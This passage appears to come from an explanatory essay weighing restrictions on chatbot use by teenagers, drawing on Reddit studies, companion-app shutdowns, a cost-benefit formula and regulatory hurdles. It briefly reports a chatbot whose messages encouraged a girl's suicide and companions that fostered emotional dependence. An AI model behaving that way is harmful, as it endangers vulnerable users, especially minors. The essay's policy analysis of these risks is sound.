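Teenagers and parents see different benefits in chatbots. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in Reddit communities for each group. Emotional support and companionship were the most common benefit in teenagers' posts, at 27%, but appeared in only 5% of parents' posts. Adults who decide on a ban may therefore underestimate what teenagers would lose. But parents sometimes see dangers just as clearly. One parent had found messages encouraging suicide in a daughter's chat history.

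*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines a larger collection of Reddit posts that software had classified as relevant to teenagers. People described chatbot companions as a source of comfort and a way to explore their identity or practice difficult social situations, but they also reported emotional dependence and trouble at school and with friends. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent grief or distress. The paper recommends technical and emotional support for people who leave. Earlier research it reviews recommends notice before access ends and a way for users to take their conversation history with them. Character.AI gave minors 27 days' notice, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users about 14 days. A restriction meant to protect people from dependence causes some harm when it takes effect, and better preparation could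 reduce that harm.

### When a restriction is worth it

The benefits and harms of a restriction also depend on how many people obey it. For each person in the restricted group, let *h* be the harm that remains after safeguards and training, and *b* the benefit of using the chatbot. Let *k* be the share who actually stop, and *x* the extra harm to each person who gets around the restriction, for example by losing protections reserved for minors or moving to a less careful chatbot. The restriction does more good than harm if

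*k*(*h* − *b*) > (1 − *k*)*x*

Suppose *h* is 10, *b* is 6 and *x* is 4, in arbitrary units. More than half the group would have to stop for the restriction to help. If *b* were 9, more than four fifths would have to stop. If the benefit exceeds the harm, no amount of enforcement makes the restriction worthwhile.

The case for restricting use is therefore strongest for minors on companion apps, provided the age checks work. Open-ended companionship is both the main thing these apps provide and the suspected source of the harm. A complete ban on a general assistant would also take away help with chemistry homework, which raises *b* without changing the danger. A narrower rule, such as no romantic role-play or a daily time limit, would take away less. But restricting a particular use requires a detector that recognizes it, and restricting an age group requires a reliable age check, so restrictions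 can fail for some of the same reasons as safeguards.

A temporary restriction also needs a way to end. Mental Health UK wants independent testers to prove that every new tool is safe and effective before anyone introduces it. The Illinois law has no procedure for exempting a chatbot, however good its results. Where a procedure exists, it may cost too much. Axios reported that the therapy chatbot Woebot shut down partly because meeting the Food and Drug Administration's standards was difficult and expensive.

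It is also hard to prove a product safe while nobody may use it. The audit of Ash was possible only because thousands of people were already talking to Ash, and simulated users might never have invented a private code of shapes and colors. Regulators could instead allow a supervised trial with consenting adults, set an acceptable failure rate in advance, and open the product to more people only if its failure rate stayed within that limit.
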